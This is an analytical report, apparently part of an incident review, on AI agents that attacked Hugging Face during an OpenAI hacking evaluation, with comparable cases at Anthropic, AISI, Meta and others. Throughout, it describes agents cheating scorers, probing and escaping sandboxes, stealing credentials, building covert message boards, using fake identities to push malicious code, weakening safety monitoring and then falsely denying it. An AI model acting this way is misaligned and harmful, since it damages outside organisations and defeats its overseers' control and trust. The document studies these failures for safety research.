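Suppose η and ψ are both 0.1 and the agent ignores the collective benefit. The tipping point is then 0.1/0.2, or 50%. If a discovery raises ψ to 0.4, the tipping point falls to 0.1/0.5, or 20%. An agent that sees a 30% chance that the scorer checks would not attack before the discovery but would attack after it, even if it ignored what the others were doing. A discovery posted on a board that everyone reads can move hundreds of agents past the tipping point at about the same time.

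In the basic model, having more attackers usually makes an agent less inclined to join, because another agent may soon find a method that works for everyone. In a bank run, by contrast, each withdrawal gives others more reason to withdraw. The model's prediction also does not fit well with the lack of free-riding that Wijk and colleagues reported.

The basic model fits the record poorly. It can't produce the long period at 22%. Its typical error in the share of agents that had joined is 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a simple S-shaped curve with no theory behind it. The error falls to 2.0 points in a version that lets agents hold different beliefs about the scorer and takes the times of the discoveries from the record. In that version, the early minority are the agents most convinced that the scorer checks, and each discovery brings in agents that are less sure. No version matches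 all six features of the record that Graber set out to explain.

Even the better versions don't explain the discoveries, which came from the few agents the model leaves out. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs or how likely they thought they were to be shut down. The model also assumes that an attack could help an agent fix its record, while many of the real agents had only a vague hope of learning something. It has no term for harm to Hugging Face, so we can't use it to estimate how much restraint would have kept the agents out.

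In one version that matches five of the six features, agents influence each other only through the public discoveries. The rush can therefore be explained without imitation, but this doesn't rule imitation out, and some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Graber suggests comparing agents that reached the board at the same time with similar budgets. If those that received assignments from a coordinator attacked earlier or more often than those that didn't, direct influence mattered. The published data don't show which agents received assignments, so only METR or OpenAI could make the comparison.

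## Was the behaviour learned in training or reasoned out on the spot?

On 13 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run, acting on its own, used a Hugging Face login token that somebody had left public. This was eight weeks before agents shared other people's Hugging Face credentials on their message board. The agent needed the same protein file that had prompted the first notes in the package store. When other searches failed, it guessed that the exercise had come from Hugging Face and used the token to look for the file there. On 26 May, other agents used exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face and asked for access to two restricted benchmark datasets.

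OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July attack. The two may be similar because agents that meet similar obstacles work out similar solutions. But a model in training gets a reward when it succeeds, so training could also have made this kind of behaviour a habit.

### What each explanation predicts

If the agents reasoned their way to the attack, each one aimed to pass, thought of an action that might help and took it, as in the decision rule p(a) − λh(a). An agent could do this without any training that involved break-ins or message boards, as long as it was capable enough to think of them.

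Now suppose that training had already rewarded probing, persistence and improvised cooperation. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward, so an agent might do these things out of habit. An extra term, b(a), can stand for the pull that training has given to an action, whether or not the action will help this time:

p(a) − λh(a) + b(a)

Suppose an agent gives no weight to outside harm and knows that a certain probe can't lead to a pass. If b(a) is zero, the agent has no reason to prefer the probe to reporting that the task is impossible, but it probes anyway if b(a) is 0.02.

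If agents reason out their methods on the spot, equally capable models that get stuck on the same task should behave similarly, whoever trained them. An agent should also stop when it has nothing to gain, and change its methods when it changes its mind about the scorer. If the behaviour is a habit learned in training, it should differ between equally capable models that were trained differently, and continue even when it no longer helps with the task.

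### What OpenAI found in its training records

After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of records of past training and evaluation runs for earlier signs of the same behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and submitted a copy, which the automatic scoring rewarded. In another, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that it had far more control over the machine than anyone had intended, and was also rewarded after using that control to change the time.

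The second task, like the spreadsheet task of 8 May, could not be done by the permitted means. OpenAI says faults like these are hard to eliminate when it trains at such a large scale.

Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the July attack. Agents mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Over one run that contributed to the internal research model, agents also increasingly probed systems outside their bounds. OpenAI points out that users often want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what training should penalise.

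Communication followed a different pattern. Over one training run, the rate of unsanctioned messages stayed roughly the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the unsanctioned communication grew out of this training. Agents sometimes left notes in shared storage for their own use or to test a system. Other agents found the notes, realised they weren't alone and began using the storage to collaborate.

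OpenAI also trained the internal model while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were open. So the agents that built a new board in July ran on a model that could have learned from the earlier one. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the agents more likely to think of building a board.

This is the best evidence for a learned habit, but growing capability could also explain the rising trends. Models usually become more capable during training, and a more capable agent finds more openings to exploit, so probing would increase even if every agent reasoned out its methods on the spot. The review also relied on what agents wrote in their chains of thought, so a change in how openly they described their probing could look like a change in how much they probed.

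### How a reward strengthens a shortcut

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt each task many times, keeps the attempts that pass and trains the model to produce more like them. Let q be the share of attempts that use a shortcut, s the chance that a shortcut passes and h the chance that an honest attempt passes. Shortcuts then make up this share of the attempts that the developer keeps:

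qs / (qs + (1 − q)h)

Suppose 1% of attempts use a shortcut and half of those pass.

| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Shortcuts as a share of all attempts | Shortcuts as a share of passing attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 34% |
| 0% | 1% | 100% |

When honest work succeeds as often as cheating, training on the attempts that pass doesn't favour either. But on an impossible task, only cheating can pass, so the model can only learn to cheat from it (unless the scorer gives credit for reporting that the task is impossible). OpenAI's training methods are more complicated than this, but they also make rewarded behaviour more likely. A small number of impossible tasks could therefore have a disproportionate effect on how much the model learns to cheat.

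Willison suspects that training is the main cause of what went wrong, because this kind of training gives a model a goal and lets it take whatever steps reach it. But a reward strengthens several tendencies at once. The agent that copied the software might have become more likely to repeat that exact trick, to explore its surroundings whenever it got stuck, or to do whatever the scorer would accept. The exact trick would have been useless in ExploitGym, but the other two tendencies would carry over easily.

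### Learning to satisfy the scorer

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training strengthens the last of these. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the scorer rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the scorer rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developer's intentions.

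To separate the two, the researchers changed what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which scorers reward one style of code and the developer prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Their measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (how often the model uses the style when the scorer favours it and the developer doesn't) − (how often it uses the style when the developer favours it and the scorer doesn't)

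A positive gap means that the model sides with the scorer.

They applied this to versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved at different points in a training run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favoured the scorer more strongly on average. Preferences between other parties, such as users and the developer, changed much less.

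The result was starker in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents had taught it that scorers reward finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they had taught it that scorers reward honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of this belief had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

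So the late version hadn't simply learned to break promises. The companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), contrasts this flexibility with a fixed trick, such as always skipping the difficult tests in a coding task. A model can learn such a trick without reasoning about the scorer, whereas a reward-seeking model works out what the scorer rewards and adapts. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray piece of text suggested that a scorer was rewarding even ones, and the model answered 4.

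Reward-seeking combines the two explanations, since the model learns the aim in training and reasons out the means on the spot. It describes much of the July attack well. The agents held back a correct flag because they believed the scorer would reject it, which a fixed habit of submitting flags wouldn't explain. OpenAI also found that the agents tried to disguise their cheating from automatic scorers, with little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers.

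Rewarding one kind of cheating can strengthen the broader aim. In an open model from OpenAI that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks, the gap in favour of the scorer averaged 86 points, compared with 33 in the ordinary version. The change was much smaller in a second model, based on Kimi K2.5, with similar training.

Højmark and colleagues didn't test the model behind the July attack. The increase in o3 also varied between tests, and the invented documents may have affected more than the beliefs they targeted. In the early version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

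### Rebuilding the steps with public models

If the behaviour came entirely from OpenAI's training runs, other companies' models shouldn't show it. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) divided the incident into four steps, built a simulated environment for each and ran it 64 times. They tested nine public models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and two versions of GLM.

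| Step | The agent's situation | Behaviour the researchers looked for | How easily it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A spreadsheet task that needs files from the internet, with no internet access | Writing to the shared package store while trying to get online | Easily |
| 2 | A missing data file, and notes that other agents seem to have left | Asking another agent for the file | Rarely |
| 3 | An impossible hacking task and a message board | Posting a way around the restrictions | Very different rates across models |
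| 4 | An impossible task in the style of ExploitGym, with methods of attack already on the board | Attacking systems outside the task to get the answer | Very often |

In the first step, GLM 5.2 tried to misuse the package store to get online in all 64 runs, and left files behind in 7. It expressed doubts about hacking in only two runs and went ahead in both. Yet in 47 runs it expressed concern that making up the missing data would be dishonest. Like the July agents that ruled out an email in the middle of a break-in, it often objected to one kind of misconduct but rarely to another. Perhaps developers have trained models much harder against inventing data than against probing a package store, though Slocum and colleagues didn't test this.

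The high rates in the first and last steps show that a model doesn't need OpenAI's training history to go beyond its scope. This fits the idea that stuck agents reason out their methods. But developers now train most leading models by rewarding success on automatically scored tasks, so models from different companies may have learned similar habits. A better comparison would use an equally capable model that never had such training, but one may not exist.

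Agents asked for help much less often. Requests became far more frequent after Slocum and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' instructions telling them they had been trained to work with other agents when it helped with a shared task. The sentence is a crude substitute for training, because an agent might also read it as permission or as a hint about what the test was looking for. Still, the increase shows that the models could already ask for help and needed little prompting to do it.

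The low rate in this step is compatible with the quick growth of the July board. If one stuck agent in a thousand would ask for help unprompted, 64 runs would have only a 6% chance of including a request. Among 4,000 stuck agents, about four would ask, and a single request was enough to start the main board. The models in Wang and colleagues' replication asked for help more readily, but they had a configuration file that pointed them to a board.

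The third step gives stronger evidence that training matters. GLM 5.2 considered other agents in its reasoning 2% of the time when there were obvious signs of them. GLM 5.3 did so 92% of the time, and often shared what it had found. General ability alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference between successive versions of one model. However, Slocum and colleagues don't know what changed between the versions, and GLM 5.3 may also have been better at noticing the signs.

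During the second step, some agents unexpectedly broke into the service running the experiment, downloaded its code and read how the researchers were scoring them. They concluded that posting a request for help would raise their score, so they posted one. The researchers excluded these runs because the agents were now asking for help only to raise their score. The runs are still good evidence of reward-seeking in public models, and of how quickly an agent's behaviour can change once it learns how it is scored.

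The reproduction leaves out a lot. Slocum and colleagues ran each step separately, with the results of earlier steps already in place, so no single agent had to go all the way from a missing file to an attack on Hugging Face. Each run had one real agent, and a program supplied the messages from its supposed peers. In the second step, some notes implied that other agents had files like the missing one, and the agent's requests depended heavily on which notes it saw. The environments were simple and gave agents few things to try, which may have pushed them towards the forbidden ones. In the last step, the task's notes included the location of the answers. Safety restrictions kept GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash out of the results for the last two steps, and the internal OpenAI model wasn't available.

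Many agents also suspected they were being tested, most often on whether they would make up data. This may have made them more careful about inventing data than about hacking. Slocum and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, and the July agents knew they were taking ExploitGym.

The researchers also call compute a "key ingredient" in reproducing the incident, meaning the compute that testers need to find the behaviour. In a second experiment, one AI agent invented scenarios, another acted in them and a third judged whether the behaviour had appeared. If a scenario has a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, testers need about 160 attempts for an 80% chance of seeing it at least once. Acting in the scenarios took by far the most compute. A version that learned from earlier attempts reached an 80% chance with 2.2 times less compute. These results don't show that an agent with a larger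 compute budget is more likely to leave its scope.

### Behaviour with no payoff

A habit learned in training should show most clearly when an agent gains nothing by acting on it. The attack on Hugging Face is a poor test because the agents didn't know that their flags would have passed, so they may have expected to gain from the attack.

Helping other agents is a better test of whether the behaviour was learned in training or reasoned out on the spot. Wijk and colleagues report that one of the agents building tools for others cited the work's "intellectual value". Agents that found the board often took a role in an existing project without much thought about whether it would help them. One saw the size of the group and wrote, "Maybe we should join reset orchestration lane."

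Some of this could still be reasoning towards a broader goal, if the agents cared whether the others passed. But they were neither asked to care about that in ExploitGym nor rewarded for it, so the obvious source is the internal model's training in collaboration. When an agent joins a project almost automatically, it looks more like a habit than a reasoned choice, although the agent may consider more than it writes down.

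A strong habit also wouldn't predict some of the agents' behaviour. Agent 49903 deleted its own program when the risk outweighed the benefit, and the agent that had hoped to find ExploitGym's targets at Hugging Face seems to have dropped the idea when its search found no connection. After the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and standing instructions from its products. The effect of whatever the agents had learned therefore depended heavily on the situation.

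### Instructions and incentives

The attack was a failure of alignment as well as containment, because the agents were trying to get a score against the wishes of the people who had set the task. Some people said afterwards that the models had only done what OpenAI asked, but this is hard to maintain. The instructions allowed only one method, the agents knew this, and even a very literal reading of the instructions doesn't lead to breaking into an outside company.

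It is less clear what kind of alignment failure this was, because OpenAI has published little about how it trained the internal model to respect limits. If the company used its normal methods, they failed badly. If it weakened them or left some out, the attack is weaker evidence against the methods and stronger evidence that OpenAI shouldn't have run the model in such a poorly contained environment.

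*OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an online essay, blames the attack and a series of other failures on faulty incentives in OpenAI's training. The incentives in ExploitGym can't be the whole explanation, because the real scorer gave the agents no reason to attack Hugging Face. An evaluation also normally measures a model without training it, so passing wouldn't have reinforced the agents' behaviour. They tried to pass anyway, presumably because training had rewarded passing.

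Incentives in training explain much more, but saying that they explain everything is uninformative, because almost everything a model does comes from its training in some sense. A useful explanation has to identify which behaviour earned rewards and how it carried over to a new situation. It also has to allow for the few agents that refused, since agents trained on the same tasks didn't all respond to the board in the same way.

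### How far the explanations combine

The agents can't have learned the whole attack in training, because they found flaws that nobody had known about. Their way of communicating also changed. The May agents had left messages in files, but in July the agents built their message board from folder names, and the agent that started the main board reasoned about using folder names as a new idea. The methods were largely improvised, though training may have made agents more likely to look for them.

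Training probably made the model determined to pass, and it may well have strengthened the tendency to probe when permitted methods failed. The evidence that training taught the model to cooperate is stronger than the evidence that it taught the model to probe. Public models seldom asked each other for help without encouragement, while OpenAI had trained its model to collaborate and found improvised communication in the training records. Out-of-bounds probing was widespread in other companies' models, so OpenAI's particular training history is less necessary to explain it.

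A model could also have learned these things without any reward for harming outsiders. Copying a hidden program or changing the time on a practice website hurts nobody outside the company. If shortcuts in training are mostly harmless to outsiders, the model gets little practice telling harmless shortcuts from harmful ones, and λ, the weight on outside harm, can stay low without anyone intending it.

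OpenAI could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the faulty tasks and one without, and running both on the same impossible exercises in isolation. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests repeatedly measuring, within a single training run, how strongly the model favours the scorer over its developer. A sudden rise could point researchers to the tasks that taught the model that unintended behaviour is rewarded.

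## Has the same pattern appeared in other incidents?

Training matched pairs of models would be slow and expensive, but other incidents already allow a rougher comparison. Agents from several developers have gone beyond their scope under conditions different from those in July.

### When the target disappears

The earliest well-known case is from 2024, when OpenAI was testing o1-preview, its first public reasoning model. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model had to break into a target machine and read a flag hidden there, but the target failed to start. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), the model scanned the network, found the service that ran the test's machines and used it to start the target. This took only a few steps and no help from other agents. The network was isolated, so nobody outside OpenAI was harmed.

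OpenAI described the episode in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. It considered the behaviour benign, since administrators often fix broken machines this way. But it also wrote that the episode showed key elements of instrumental convergence, because the model had found its goal impossible, gained more access and used that access to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

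Several attacks by Anthropic's Claude models also followed obstacles of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents, and a longer Anthropic assessment in September added a fourth. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, a company that builds security tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, without the classifiers that protect Anthropic's products.

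In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times. Meanwhile, it looked for other ways in and gained administrator access to a third party's machine, which it believed was part of the exercise. It stopped when it ran out of tokens.

An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other systems, decided that the ones near its target belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

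Claude Opus 4.7 could still attack its intended target but couldn't find the flag. After about 1,800 actions, it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. Three other runs of the exercise attacked the same company.

Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an extra instruction that allowed it to end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In replays from the point where the target shut down, the model always ended the task within four turns. But in replays from a later point, after it had begun to look elsewhere and its reasoning had raised the question of whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time.

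An agent that cared only about passing would have refused the offer to give up without penalty, because giving up couldn't earn a pass. So either the model also cared about something else, or it took "no penalty" to mean that stopping was as good as passing. Opus 4.6 is even harder to explain as an agent that cared only about passing, since it attacked an outsider after trying to quit. An agent with no option but to carry on may attack outsiders even if it isn't very determined to pass.

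### Getting what the plan needs

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. Its task was to hack a fictional company, and it decided to plant a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, inside a simulation, but the model had access to the real PyPI.

To publish the package, the model needed an account, which required an email address. The email providers it tried required a phone number, and a phone number cost money, so the model looked for money, including cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. It published the package about 1,300 actions after settling on the plan. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new software. One of these systems leaked credentials,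 and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

This is a real counterpart to Omohundro's chess robot, which would seek money for books and tutors. The model sought money only to buy a phone number, and it went ahead without either once it found a cheaper way.

A case from Alibaba looks similar but is harder to interpret. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent for programming tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting. But the traffic kept coming back, and its timing matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had probed internal networks, opened a remote connection to an outside address and used the servers' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency.

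The researchers call these actions "instrumental side effects", but they also write that the tasks neither requested nor required them. If mining didn't help with a task, it wasn't instrumental to that task. Mining also used computing power the agent already had, so it doesn't show an agent acquiring more. The agent may have been pursuing money as a means to something else, or mining may have been a pointless habit that training produced from the varied actions a model tries while it learns. The researchers don't report the agent's reasoning, which might have shown which explanation was right. The case shows that an agent in training can do dangerous things nobody asked for, but it is weak evidence that a narrow goal was the reason.

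### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on the faulty set-up and thought its models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now sees two faults in the models, recklessness and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue).

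The decision rule p(a) − λh(a) helps separate these. An agent that thinks a target is simulated will estimate the harm, h, as zero, so it may attack even if λ is high. If that is the whole explanation, showing the agent that the target is real should stop it. Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of three incidents with altered evidence, and the three models responded differently.

When Anthropic inserted a statement into the research model's reasoning that the situation was real, the model stopped in every replay, so its mistaken belief that the situation was not real mattered a great deal. Without that statement, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, even though these began at the point where it had originally recognised the company. In July, Anthropic had cautiously treated the model's original decision to stop as a hopeful sign about newer models, but it may have been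 mostly luck.

Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real but assumed that it had permission. Adding a record showing that the company was a long-established business only reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged it from 69% to 67%. A banner forbidding access reduced the share to 23%, and most of that engagement was harmless reading. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

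Stronger evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that possibility, from about 11% of replays to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when told unmistakably that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains less of its behaviour than it seemed to in July.

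Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of real systems when it had no task to finish. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. A long run may make this bias worse. A reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that a large compute budget can also matter because an instruction can lose its effect as the agent continues to act.

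Anthropic was studying its own models and used AI graders for much of the work. Many of the replays started when an attack was under way, which may have made the models less likely to stop. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

### Fake identities and public notes

The UK's AISI had a case involving more deception in late July, separate from the test in which a model tried to get into AISI's own systems. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

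In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The July agents at OpenAI had ruled out even sending a polite email to a researcher, and Mythos 5 itself did not try to hide its actions in Anthropic's test. An agent's restraint in one situation is evidently a poor guide to its behavior in another, even with the same model.

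In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without leaving its scope. That fits the pattern of the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. A blocked route may make an agent more likely to leave its scope, but agents also did so in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

AISI's agents also created a way to communicate. One left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. The agents at OpenAI had also used a software-sharing tool to share their work, but AISI's agents did so on the open internet.

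### Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reports that Meta described the behaviour as similar to the earlier cases and promised a full account. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this case and Anthropic's, but not OpenAI's, to configuration errors. A spokesperson quoted in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) said that Irregular's test had the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had disclosed. The Meta and Claude cases therefore shouldn't count as five independent pieces of evidence about how often agents attack outsiders, but they do suggest that models from two developers can respond to the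 same fault in similar ways.

Google also confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported in September that there were three such companies.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government hadn't learned of the breach until September, and that the prime minister considered its direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. Agents may not need to search for long before they overreach in this way. In Wang and colleagues' replication, agents used a saved login to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions.

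ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the July attack with the cases whose conditions are best known.

| Case | Narrow goal | Intended route blocked | Large budget | Channel between agents | Aware of being out of scope |
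|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | Yes, for many agents | Yes, days for some | Yes, about 1,200 agents | Yes |
| o1-preview, 2024 | Yes | Yes, target didn't start | A few steps were enough | No | Unclear |
| ROME, 2025 | Yes, programming tasks | No sign of this | Unclear | No sign of one | Unclear |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes, target unreachable | Yes, many hours | No | No, assumed systems were part of the exercise |
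| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Partly, couldn't find the flag | Yes, many hours | No | Knew the target was real but assumed permission |
| Claude research model | Yes | Yes, target shut down | Yes, many hours | No | Only near the end |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Unclear | Yes, many hours | No | Dismissed strong evidence |
| AISI test, 2026 | Yes | In some runs | Activity over four days | Yes, public messages | Mixed evidence |

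A single agent can reach outside systems without a channel to other agents. The Claude models already had an open path to the internet, and according to Anthropic they used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, that one agent could carry out alone. This is consistent with the earlier calculation about pooling discoveries, in which a channel mattered most for attacks that needed several rare finds.

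The July attack was much larger than any of the Claude incidents. The most serious effect Anthropic found in those was access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The channel probably contributed to this difference, but OpenAI was also running far more agents, and the models' training and the targets differed, so this comparison isn't enough to separate the causes.

The table can't show whether a narrow goal is necessary either, because every case in it has one. Nearly all of the cases were also hacking tests, in which the agent was supposed to attack something. Anthropic therefore built simulated tasks in ordinary software and data work that an agent couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The share of runs in which a model tried to get out ranged from zero for Mythos 5.1 to 70% for Sonnet 4.6. The behaviour therefore also occurs outside hacking tests, and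 its frequency can vary widely between models given the same goal and the same obstacle.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The agent had a task that it couldn't solve honestly, a warning that unrelated exploits wouldn't count, and a message board where other agents had explained how to attack Hugging Face. None of the eight released or production models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. A narrow goal, an impossible task and a message board were not enough by themselves to cause an attack, which strengthens the case that training matters. The result conflicts somewhat with the high attack rates that Slocum and colleagues found in their own version of this step, so small differences between simulations may have large effects.

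### How many runs were uneventful?

The table includes only cases where something went wrong, so it is hard to say how much each condition contributed. Suppose that four in five incidents involve a blocked route. If only one in twenty of all runs has a blocked route, runs with one are 76 times as likely as others to end in an incident. If four in five of all runs have one, the blocked route makes no difference. The incidents would look the same in both situations, so distinguishing between them requires data on runs where nothing went wrong.

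Two organisations have published figures that include those runs. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six with unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 23,500. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in twelve. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI's comes from a single difficult exercise with deliberate internet access and counts failed attempts as well as successful break-ins. AISI's rate also varied between models, from 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 to 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents in some runs used what agents in earlier runs had left on GitHub, so the runs weren't fully independent.

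Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar severity. That is about one run in 69 million. The rate fell so far mainly because the search included a very large number of runs in which a model had little reason or opportunity to attack anyone.

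Anthropic's simulated hacking tests come closer than any of these figures to measuring how likely a stuck agent with internet access is to attack an outsider, because the tests could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these tests. In every run where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, it also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

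METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but it wasn't designed to measure how common they are. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of the 44, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. The list also covers many kinds of misconduct besides attacks on outsiders, and METR can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse incidents. METR first collected the cases in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and companies could withdraw from that report without public notice and remove non-public information about themselves.

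AI companies may not know about their own incidents. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and it found the January incident only in August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. By 30 July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The disclosures in the summer of 2026 therefore partly reflect a sudden increase in searching, and they don't by themselves show that such attacks were becoming more common.

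Public reports can also make agents look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reported incidents against more detailed sources and corrected 76 of their records. Two reports conflicted with their sources. One of them blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster attributed the deletion to human error. Wang and colleagues then studied 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 of which involved no attacker. In those 62, the agents did their assigned tasks but missed an ordinary hazard, like the shared database in the Replit case. Such accidents can happen without an agent resorting to increasingly extreme means.

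The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To calculate how often such incidents happen, companies would also have to count the runs in which an agent faced the same obstacle with the same access but stayed within its scope.

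## Is this instrumental convergence?

Nobody had asked Claude Mythos 5 to look for money to buy a phone number, or asked the July agents to collect credentials for a company that had no part in their test. Some commentators saw the attack on Hugging Face as instrumental convergence and others saw it as ordinary cheating, but they were often arguing about different claims.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

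The weak claim is that the agents adopted instrumental goals nobody had given them. The strong claim is that AI agents tend to preserve themselves, gather resources and resist correction, whatever their final goal.

One well-documented case can establish the weak claim, but the records must show that an agent pursued something nobody had asked it to pursue, and that it did so because it expected this to help with its task. The July records show this for many agents. These agents wrote that they wanted credentials so they could open restricted datasets, and that they wanted the datasets so they could learn about the scorer. Some agents joined in with little thought about the benefit, but the weak claim doesn't require every agent to have reasoned this way.

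The strong claim is that, for most final goals, a large share of agents with that goal will go after a certain means, such as wider access, when they get the chance. Supporting it takes evidence from many goals. The July attack shows that the share can be large when the goal is passing ExploitGym. The number of attackers doesn't help much, because all 700 had been given the same kind of goal. It also matters which means the agents go after, since continuing to run is useful for nearly all goals, but a stranger's Hugging Face password is useful for very few.

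### Bostrom's list and the July agents

Resource acquisition is the item on Bostrom's list of five that best fits what the agents did. They collected credentials, took over machines and copied private code. They could already reach the internet through the package store, but they took over the application on Modal because it was a more flexible base. On 13 July, some of the remaining agents gained administrator access to the store. Wijk and colleagues don't know whether the agents used that access, which would have made their project to swap targets easier.

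There is also some evidence that agents with other goals seek access. In OpenAI's training records, agents sought access they weren't supposed to have while filling in a spreadsheet, looking for a protein file, copying a piece of software and setting the time on a practice website. These cases go somewhat beyond the weak claim. But OpenAI found them by searching for misbehaviour, and in most of them something blocked the permitted route, so they don't show how often agents seek access when they can complete the task without it.

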